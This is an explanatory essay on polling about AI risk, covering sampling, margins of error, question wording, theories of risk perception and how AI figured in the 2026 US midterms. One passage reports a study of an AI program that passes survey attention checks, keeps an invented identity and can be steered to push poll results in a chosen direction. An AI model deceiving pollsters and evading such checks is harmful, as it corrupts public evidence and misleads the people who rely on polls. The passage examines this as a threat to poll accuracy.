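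Volunteer panels, also called opt-in panels, are made up of people who sign up themselves, often for small rewards, instead of being selected at random. The pollster then weights the responses so that the sample resembles the country's population. YouGov recruits its panel this way. Volunteers are much cheaper to reach, and on widely held opinions the results can be close to those of random panels, as the question about AI's pace shows.

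Volunteer panels are least accurate on rare opinions. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its random panel the same question, 3 per cent agreed. People who click through a survey to collect the reward will agree with almost anything, and a few of them are enough to make a rare view look common.

This is also why no poll could count the people who might use AI for mass murder. In the earlier illustration, one user in ten million was intent on mass harm. A poll of 5,000 people would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of including one such user. If 1 per cent of respondents answered a yes-or-no question about this intent at random, about 25 people would also falsely answer yes.

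### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error describes how far a result might be from the truth because chance picked one set of people rather than another. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* is the number of people. The margin is largest when *p* is 0.5, so pollsters normally quote that figure. For the 3,488 people in Pew's June survey, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,488), or about 1.7 percentage points.

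Pew publishes a margin of error of 1.8 points, which is 0.1 points larger than it would be without weighting. Weighting counts some people more than others, which makes a sample less precise than a simple random sample of the same size. The effect is larger in AP-NORC's poll. Its 2,140 adults would give a margin of 2.1 points before weighting, but the published margin is 2.9, about what a simple random sample of 1,140 people would give.

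Pew's result of 52 per cent therefore means the true figure is probably between 50 and 54 per cent, counting only sampling error. The difference between two polls is less certain than either result. If each poll has a margin of 1.8 points, the margin on the difference is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. The rise in concern from 50 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in 2026 could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 37 per cent in 2021 is too large for chance to explain.

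News reports often ignore the margin of error when they compare polls. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 per cent of people thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent a month earlier. Each poll has a margin of error of three points, so the margin on the change is about four points. The rise is smaller than that, so these two polls can't establish a "new high", though there may have been one.

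Margins of error are also larger for small groups. In Pew's February survey, the margin was 1.6 points for the full sample, 4.3 points for the 723 people under 30, and 10 points for the 127 people who had heard nothing at all about AI. Half of those 127 were unsure how AI would affect society, but with that margin the true share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error for polls of volunteers too. A YouGov survey for CBS News in May reported a margin of 2.7 points for 2,064 adults. Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Maryland survey that drew on several opt-in panels, reported 2.9 points for its national sample of 2,509. The formula assumes a random sample, so for volunteers the margin covers only how much results would vary between samples of similar volunteers, not how volunteers differ from everyone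 else.

### Five ways of asking about AI

Roser, writing for the website Our World in Data, compared five surveys from 2026 to see whether question wording changes the overall findings. All five chose people at random and published their exact questions.

| Survey | Time in 2026 | Adults | How it reached them | Margin before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June | 3,488 | Random panel | 1.7 points |
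| Gallup and Bentley University | May | 3,270 | Random panel | 1.7 points |
| Quinnipiac | March | 1,397 | Random telephone numbers | 2.6 points |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June and July | 1,320 | Random panel | 2.7 points |
| Ipsos, for ABC News and the Washington Post | October | 2,545 | Random panel | 1.9 points |

More people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys, but the proportions varied a great deal, mainly because some surveys offered a middle answer. Pew and Gallup both offered one, and only 9 per cent of people in each survey answered positively. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55 per cent said more harm and 34 per cent said more good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's.

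If the same people had answered both questions and nobody who took a side in Pew's survey had switched, Quinnipiac's result would require about 25 of the 37 percentage points in Pew's middle group to move to "more good" and only three to "more harm". Many people who describe their feelings as mixed may therefore lean towards AI when a pollster makes them choose. The difference could also come from the subjects of the questions, since a person can be uneasy about AI in general and still expect it to be useful at work.

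The March Quinnipiac poll asked about concern and excitement separately. It found that 80 per cent of people were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35 per cent were very or somewhat excited, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction*. These figures add up to 115 per cent, so at least 15 per cent of people must have been both. A question that makes people choose between concern and excitement misses this group unless it offers a middle answer, as Pew's does.

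Roser's title, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, is slightly overstated. It holds for general questions about AI, but people are more positive about the chatbots they use themselves. In Pew's February survey, 30 per cent of adults thought using chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent thought it hurt. The two findings are compatible because a person may find a tool useful and still worry about what strangers will do with it.

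A poll without a middle answer can also record a preference where people barely have one. In an April poll by Fox News, 51 per cent of registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 per cent said Republicans would, leaving almost nobody undecided. When AP-NORC let people choose neither party or both, about four in ten trusted neither on AI and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. This suggests that most people have no preference between the parties on AI, and that the Fox News result shows which way people lean when they have to pick one.

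### Agreement, order and lists

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. Suppose 10 per cent of respondents always agree, and the other 90 per cent are evenly split on whether companies should be free to publish powerful models. Then 55 per cent will agree with the statement that companies should be free to do so, and 55 per cent will also agree with the statement that the government should stop them, so each side could truthfully claim a majority. Pollsters can avoid this problem by asking people to choose between two statements, as Quinnipiac did in its question about humans and AI agents.

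The order of answers also matters, since people reading a screen tend to pick options near the top and people on the telephone tend to remember the last one they heard. Pew therefore reverses the order of the main answers for some respondents. If four people in a hundred always pick the first answer and the rest are evenly split, the result will be 52 to 48 in one order and 48 to 52 in the other, so the errors cancel out when half the sample sees each order. Pew also varies whether people rate the government or AI companies first, because thinking about one could affect their view of the other.

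A poll that asks people to rate a fixed list can't measure their concern about anything left off it. The AP-NORC poll asked how important various goals should be for the US government. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also rated limiting environmental damage and helping the economy grow as highly important. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. None of these six goals was about stopping criminals or terrorists, so the results don't show how preventing misuse would have ranked.

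In February, Pew used an open question, which people answer in their own words, to ask what type of AI first came to mind. Twenty-nine per cent mentioned chatbots, 8 per cent robots or science fiction, and 1 per cent scams, fraud or impersonation. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned AI agents. Pew asked about types of AI rather than dangers, so the answers don't measure fear. They do suggest that many people polled on "AI risk" are thinking about a chatbot, and that far more people would pick fraud from a list than mention it unprompted.

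### Asking for the chance of a disaster

Polls about rare disasters usually ask people to rate the risk in words rather than numbers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. One person may take "moderate" to mean a 50% chance and another a 2% chance, though even 2% would be an enormous risk when the outcome is the end of humanity.

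Asking for a percentage solves this problem but creates others. Some people say "50 per cent" when they mean they have no idea. Many round to multiples of five or ten, so they have no convenient answer between 0 and 5 per cent, where most estimates for a rare event should lie. A few high answers can then dominate the mean. If 90 people say 1 per cent and 10 say 50 per cent, the mean is 5.9 per cent but the median, the middle person's answer, is 1 per cent.

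A pollster can help by offering answers such as "one in a thousand" and "one in a million", but these options suggest to respondents which answers are sensible. Some forecasters in the Active Site study had long practice at such estimates, whereas a member of the public who has never thought about the question is more likely to be expressing a feeling. Public estimates of AI catastrophe are therefore useful mainly for comparing answers to the same question across groups or years, and should not be used in a calculation like Righetti's.

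### Concern, priority and cost

People can say that every problem on a list is important, so pollsters who want to measure priority have to make them choose. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), for example, asked likely voters to name the biggest issue facing the country, and then the second biggest, from 16 options in random order. If 100 voters are all very concerned about AI but 95 of them are more concerned about something else, AI scores 100 per cent for concern and 5 per cent as the top priority, which is the figure a politician needs when deciding what to campaign on.

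Support for safety standards doesn't necessarily show that people would accept a trade-off to get them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but most Americans already think that AI is developing too fast. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent said that slowing it down would be a good thing and 13 per cent said it would be a bad thing. Most people who had an opinion therefore saw a slowdown as another benefit.

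Reuters also reports answers to a harder question, which set safety against something else people might value. Seventy-three per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 per cent thought it more important to keep a lead over other countries. The question may still favour the first answer, because a lead is abstract and hardly anyone wants to speak against responsibility. Quinnipiac offered four choices about pace. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. Support therefore depends on how strong the proposed action is, which a single yes-or-no question would miss.

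A better poll question would name a specific burden on the respondent. Stopping misuse could require people to show identification to use a chatbot, let a company keep their conversations for 30 days, accept more refusals to innocent questions about medicine, or pay higher taxes for hospital computer security. People who support safeguards in general may object to some of these measures, while others may accept them readily.

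### The missing question about open models

None of the results above measures whether people want developers to publish the weights of powerful models, or who they think should have access to models too dangerous to release to everyone. The questions Pew has published from its February survey range from doorbells to companionship but cover neither subject. That a majority wants AI to slow down does not necessarily mean it opposes open release, because someone who distrusts the large companies could want both slower development and open weights.

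The public seems reluctant to trust the institutions likely to control access to powerful AI. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust is a problem for a policy that would leave the strongest models with a few companies and a government department, though people might still prefer that to criminals having access.

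Any poll on open weights would have to explain them first, and the explanation could determine the result. A pollster might ask, "Should companies be allowed to publish AI models that terrorists could download and alter?" or "Should researchers and small businesses be allowed to download AI models, or should a few large companies control them?" Both questions describe open release accurately, but each presents only one side. A careful pollster would give every respondent the main arguments on each side, or give different versions to random halves of the sample and publish the difference in results. A large difference would mean that most people had no settled opinion before the poll.

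Organisations with something to gain pay for many polls on AI policy. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, published *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters from web panels. Polls for companies that sell open models or access to closed ones deserve the same checks as polls for groups that want stricter rules. The most useful checks are whether the sponsor published the exact wording and order of all its questions, how it found the respondents, and whether it released every result. A poll's questions can be fair or poor whether or not its sponsor is biased.

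### AI programs that answer surveys

Misuse of AI now also threatens the accuracy of polls. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in the journal *PNAS* that an AI program built to answer surveys had passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Pollsters use these checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, to catch careless people and crude bots. Westwood's program maintained a consistent invented identity, kept track of its earlier answers, and could follow instructions to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

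A small number of such programs could change a poll's headline result. If 1,000 real people are evenly split on a question and 50 programs all give the same answer, the result becomes 52.4 to 47.6 per cent. One person could do this to earn money from the rewards, or to make a policy look more popular than it is. AIPI weights its respondents partly by whether they pass attention checks. This is a sensible precaution against careless people, but it would do little against programs that nearly always pass.

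Westwood showed what such a program could do but didn't measure how many are already answering polls. Volunteer panels are the most exposed, because anyone can sign up. Pew sends each invitation to its panel to a randomly chosen address, so a stranger can't enrol a thousand programs. A genuine member could still let a chatbot fill in the survey and keep the $5, but that member can submit only one set of answers.

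Pollsters have also begun to use AI. YouGov sells a service in which "AI twins" answer a client's questions instantly and real panel members then check the results within 30 minutes. Simulated people may reproduce opinions from earlier surveys, but they are a poor way to find out whether the public has changed its mind or what it thinks about something new, so the real people's answers are the evidence.

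YouGov also offers an AI interviewer that talks to real people. An ordinary poll has everyone choose from the same fixed answers. A human interviewer can ask what someone meant, but is too expensive to use with thousands of people. An AI interviewer can ask an open question, read the reply and choose a follow-up. It could ask the 52 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll which humans they were afraid of, to separate those who fear scammers from those who fear governments.

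The drawback of AI interviewers is that each person gets a slightly different interview. A follow-up such as "Are you worried about terrorists?" may suggest a fear that one person didn't already have, while another person may never be asked the question. People might also be more polite about AI when talking to one. A pollster could test for this by randomly assigning people to an AI or human interviewer with the same opening questions, then comparing what the two groups say they fear.

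## How people form opinions about AI risk

Hardly anyone who answers a poll about AI has seen an AI-assisted attack, and few could judge whether a chatbot would help a novice in a laboratory. Decades before chatbots, researchers studying opinions about nuclear power, toxic waste and ordinary politics developed the main explanations of how people form views without such experience or expertise.

### Dread, amplification and what comes to mind

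In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic explained why the public and experts rank dangers differently. Slovic and colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how well people could control them and how many they might kill at once. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on "dread" if it seems uncontrollable, deadly and potentially catastrophic, and high on "unknown risk" if it is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The more dread a hazard inspired, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts, whose rankings closely followed yearly deaths, ranked it 20th.

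If this account is right, people will want much stricter rules to prevent an AI-designed epidemic than to prevent AI-written phishing, even if they think the epidemic is far less likely. Phishing is familiar, rarely kills anyone and harms one victim at a time.

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson et al., 1988) describes how journalists, officials, campaigners and companies pass on some facts about a hazard, leave out others and add their own interpretations. The public's reaction can then cause further damage, which makes more news. In 1987, scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 had traces of contamination, but some 112,000 went to be checked, and buyers elsewhere avoided the region's products. The same process can also cause a common harm to get little attention.

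Kasperson's account predicts that concern about misuse will follow media coverage and official reactions more closely than it follows the number of victims. Sexualised images made with Grok appeared in public, and several governments announced investigations within weeks. Investment fraud happens in private, and its victims may be too embarrassed to talk about it.

The political scientist John Zaller doubted that most people have settled opinions. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), he argued that people hold many partly conflicting "considerations" and answer a poll question from the few that come to mind, usually recent ones. Suppose 60 per cent of a person's considerations about AI are worrying, and the person answers each poll from one picked at random. The chance of giving the same answer in two polls is 0.6² + 0.4², or only 52 per cent. Yet a poll of thousands of such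 people would find about 60 per cent worried each time. Many people could therefore be changing their answers between Pew's polls, even though the level of concern Pew has measured has been steady since 2023.

Zaller's account predicts that survey answers about open-weight models will be especially unstable, since most people have heard little about them. It also predicts that a party's supporters will agree with each other as long as its leaders do, and that the most attentive supporters will divide first if the leaders disagree.

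All three accounts could be right, but they differ about what happens to concern after an attack drops out of the news. Zaller would expect it to fade as people hear about other things. On Slovic's account, it is more likely to last, because the hazard is still as dreadful and unfamiliar as before.

### Whether extinction crowds out other fears

Critics of the AI debate often complain that stories about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with 10,800 people recruited online in the United States and Britain in 2024. They randomly gave people five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes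 were and how much they would matter.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average ratings compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5 scale) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
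| Impact of immediate harm (1–10 scale) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and corrected for the number of tests, since three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After the correction, only the two results in the top row and the 0.18 were clearly different from zero. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the distraction theory, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it.

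This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals care less about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but legislatures have limited time, so debating extinction leaves less of it for problems such as fraud. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts the result for individuals but leaves open whether such stories affect funding and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions another step in the distraction argument, the claim that talk of extinction drives hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction.

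The ratings also count against a simple version of Slovic's theory. People thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to cause it. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though existential harm would mean the end of humanity. Either they were not thinking about extinction literally, or a ten-point scale is too short to express the difference.

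In their experiment, Hoes and Gilardi counted fake pornography and misinformation as immediate harms, while their stories about existential risk described AI escaping human control. An epidemic started by a terrorist using a chatbot fits neither category well, so the experiment can't show whether stories about bioterrorism make people care less about scams.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI threatens extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked more questions.

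For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this overstates the shift because people chose from seven bands, some 20 points wide.

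| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Zaller's account would explain why newcomers' opinions changed most. If someone has two worrying considerations and two reassuring ones, adding four worrying ones raises the worrying share from 50 to 75 per cent. For someone who starts with 20 of each, the same four raise it only to about 55 per cent.

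But the study had no control group, such as people who answered both surveys but heard a different talk. Audience members may have given the answers they thought the speaker, one of the two researchers, wanted. Forty people answered only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed by the talk. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who had just learned a lot might have decided they had known little before, which would create some of the pattern in the table. The audience was also unusual, since its average estimate beforehand was about three times the 16.2 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023.

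### The wording and the message

Writers often describe AI in human terms, as something that "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that this misleads people about what it can do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao et al., 2026) tested this with 718 Americans recruited online. Each read seven or eight pages about either language models or systems that recommend films and products. Half of the versions used human-like language, while the rest gave the same facts in plainer terms, such as saying that a model "exhibits patterns" rather than that it behaves in certain ways.

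Hou and colleagues found that human-like language made little or no difference. They compared 13 outcomes, including who should take the blame for harm and whether humans might lose control of AI. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. A small effect could still build up over years of reading, and a single session would not detect that.

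Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith that testing could make AI safe. The first change is more convincing because people answered the same question before and after reading. The questions about testing, including one on how far it can prevent harmful use, were different the second time, which may explain part of that change. It was unclear whether people's views on losing control of AI changed, even though the articles were about catastrophe.

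This research has mostly treated misuse as a secondary topic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly gave AI experts one of four texts, including Bill Joy's essay about "extreme individuals" and a *Wired* article about a way to block malicious uses of AI. The *Wired* article was the baseline because it did not mention extinction. None of these experiments measured how the public responds to a message about criminals using an open-weight model. An experiment could test this by randomly varying whether the misuser is a loner, a gang or a government and whether the model is hosted or open-weight, then asking people again a month later to see whether any effect lasted.

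### What goes with fear of AI

Without experiments, researchers can find out who worries about AI more easily than why. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China, India and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk, and people who knew more about AI, supported regulation more strongly. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no clear difference.

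A survey correlation between fear of AI and support for regulation does not establish that fear causes the support. People who already dislike big companies might both want them regulated and be more willing to believe that their products are dangerous. A general tendency to worry could also produce the two answers. Asking more people the same questions would not separate these explanations.

In another part of the study, Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety before innovation than one that did the reverse. Because the features were assigned at random, the policy's priority must have caused the difference. The policies concerned workplaces, policing and warfare, so the result doesn't show what people would give up to prevent misuse by individuals.

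It is also hard to tell how personal use affects people's fear of AI. If regular chatbot users are less afraid, familiarity might have reassured them, as Slovic's account suggests, or fearful people might avoid chatbots. The number of users has grown enormously while the concern Pew measures has not fallen, which suggests that use does not reassure people much. But worse news could have alarmed people enough to offset any reassurance from familiarity.

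Jobs may matter more than misuse to many people. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were starting. Mamo thought voters were angry less about any one thing AI did than about a world "spinning faster and less and less in their control". Lack of control is a large part of what Slovic meant by dread. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, though, support for regulation did not clearly differ by occupation, so either the fear of losing work is widespread or it isn't why people want regulation.

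News of an attack should also raise concern, but its effect is hard to isolate. The jump in Pew's figures between 2022 and 2023 came as ChatGPT became famous and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a public statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Either of these, or the coverage of them, could explain the jump. A survey that happened to be under way when a major attack became public would be a better test, because researchers could compare people who answered just before the news with people who answered just after.

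### Warnings from companies that sell AI

AI companies are an unusual source of alarm because few industries warn the public that their products might help someone commit mass murder. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said at the webinar Mills covered that executives' warnings about jobs and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties. This is his informed opinion rather than a measured effect.

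Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings about their own models are marketing, since a product that could endanger the world must be powerful. How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is dangerous, and expects the company to warn the public 90 per cent of the time if it is. If the reader trusts the company to warn about a harmless model only 10 per cent of the time, hearing a warning should raise that 20 per cent to 69 per cent. If the reader thinks the company would warn about a harmless model 60 per cent of the time, because the publicity is useful, it should rise only to 27 per cent.

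Actions that lose a company money are more persuasive than its words. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos from the public, although the restriction also made organisations compete for access. Evidence from people with nothing to sell is even more persuasive. Someone who dismisses Anthropic's claims about hacking can look at the UK AI Security Institute's tests, in which models broke into a hardened network.

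Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily make people less worried about AI. A person might disbelieve an executive's warning about terrorists and conclude that the executive is the danger. At the same webinar, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, described the industry's message as a request to be regulated, but not too much. People who hear the warnings that way may come to favour strict rules for AI companies without becoming more afraid of what a stranger could do with an open-weight model.

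### When the parties seem to divide

In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In YouGov's September 2026 poll, Democrats were 24 percentage points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious". Together, these results look like a sudden split between the parties.

Much of the apparent split could come from how the two organisations worded their questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov asked how serious the risks were and found a gap only in the strongest answer. If equal shares of both parties thought the risks were serious but more Republicans chose a milder word, the strongest answer alone would still show a gap. Pew also counts independents who lean towards a party as members of that party. YouGov reported independents separately, so committed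 supporters, who usually differ more between parties, make up more of its party figures.

Republicans and Democrats still agreed on questions about local effects. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) covers a September poll on AI's environmental impact. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of people opposed an AI data centre in their area, with broad agreement across the political spectrum.

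Even so, some of the gap may be real, because party leaders had begun to send different messages. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes how, by August, President Trump had defended the industry in response to growing local opposition to data centres. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Zaller would expect supporters who follow politics to notice these messages and their opinions to diverge.

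Republicans heard more than one message, however. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash against AI that united the left-wing senator with Trump's former strategist. Republicans also ran advertisements against data centres (MPR News, *Voters are fed up with data centers*, 2026). By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on advertisements mentioning data centres.

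Politicians may also have followed voters rather than led them. Mamo pointed out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Pollsters would have to ask supporters of both parties the same question, in the same words, year after year to find out whether the parties have moved apart. Researchers could test whether leaders caused the change by telling some people, chosen at random, where their party's leaders stand before asking for their own view.

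### Whether AI moved votes in 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and commentators immediately disagreed about whether AI as an issue had helped them win. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres helped. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

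Polls differ on how much AI matters to voters. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) tries to explain why only 3 per cent of respondents to an October NBC poll called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, told a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 per cent. Huang (2026), in *国际观察丨美国中期选举*, cites a Pew poll in which voters ranked AI 11th of 16 issues.

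These figures are compatible, because a voter can have many major factors but only one top issue. None of them measures whether anyone would have voted differently if AI had not come up. A lifelong Democrat who hates data centres can truthfully call them a major factor even if they would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

The same difficulty affects the link between opinions and votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, and says the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted mainly for Republicans. Democrats won easily for many reasons, so they would have done well among supporters of almost any popular cause.

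NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage in battleground voters' trust on data centres. Climate Power, which campaigns on climate change, released the poll, and greater trust on an issue does not necessarily win votes.

Reason argues that data centres mattered because people feared higher electricity bills, and the cost of living was the top concern for more voters than any other issue. It also acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centres as well, which made it hard to stand out. Democrats might also have used these advertisements more in districts they were already likely to lose. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin,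 Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes a middle view close to Reason's, that AI was rarely the only reason for a vote but probably added to decisive concerns such as the economy and corruption.

Campaign spending is not a clearer test either. Gage counts $72.3 million from political groups focused on AI, including $27.9 million from groups opposed to strict regulation. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the largest general-election bet by the industry's side lost, as did most of the Republicans it backed. All eleven candidates targeted by two groups critical of the industry also lost. If each had an 80 per cent chance of losing anyway, all eleven would lose about 9 per cent of the time. The chance would be higher in a landslide, because a national swing affects many races at once.

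The local ballot measures are the best evidence that voters acted on their opinions, because people were voting on data centres or development rather than on a candidate. The side opposed to development won 40 of the 41 measures, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

But the votes were about much more than AI. Mills lists electricity bills, water use and the environment among people's objections to data centres, and some participants in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether the buildings would expand surveillance. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centres a "convenient proxy" for larger arguments about the future, including anger at billionaires and inequality. A vote against a local data centre is therefore very weak evidence of who the voter thinks should be able to download a powerful model.
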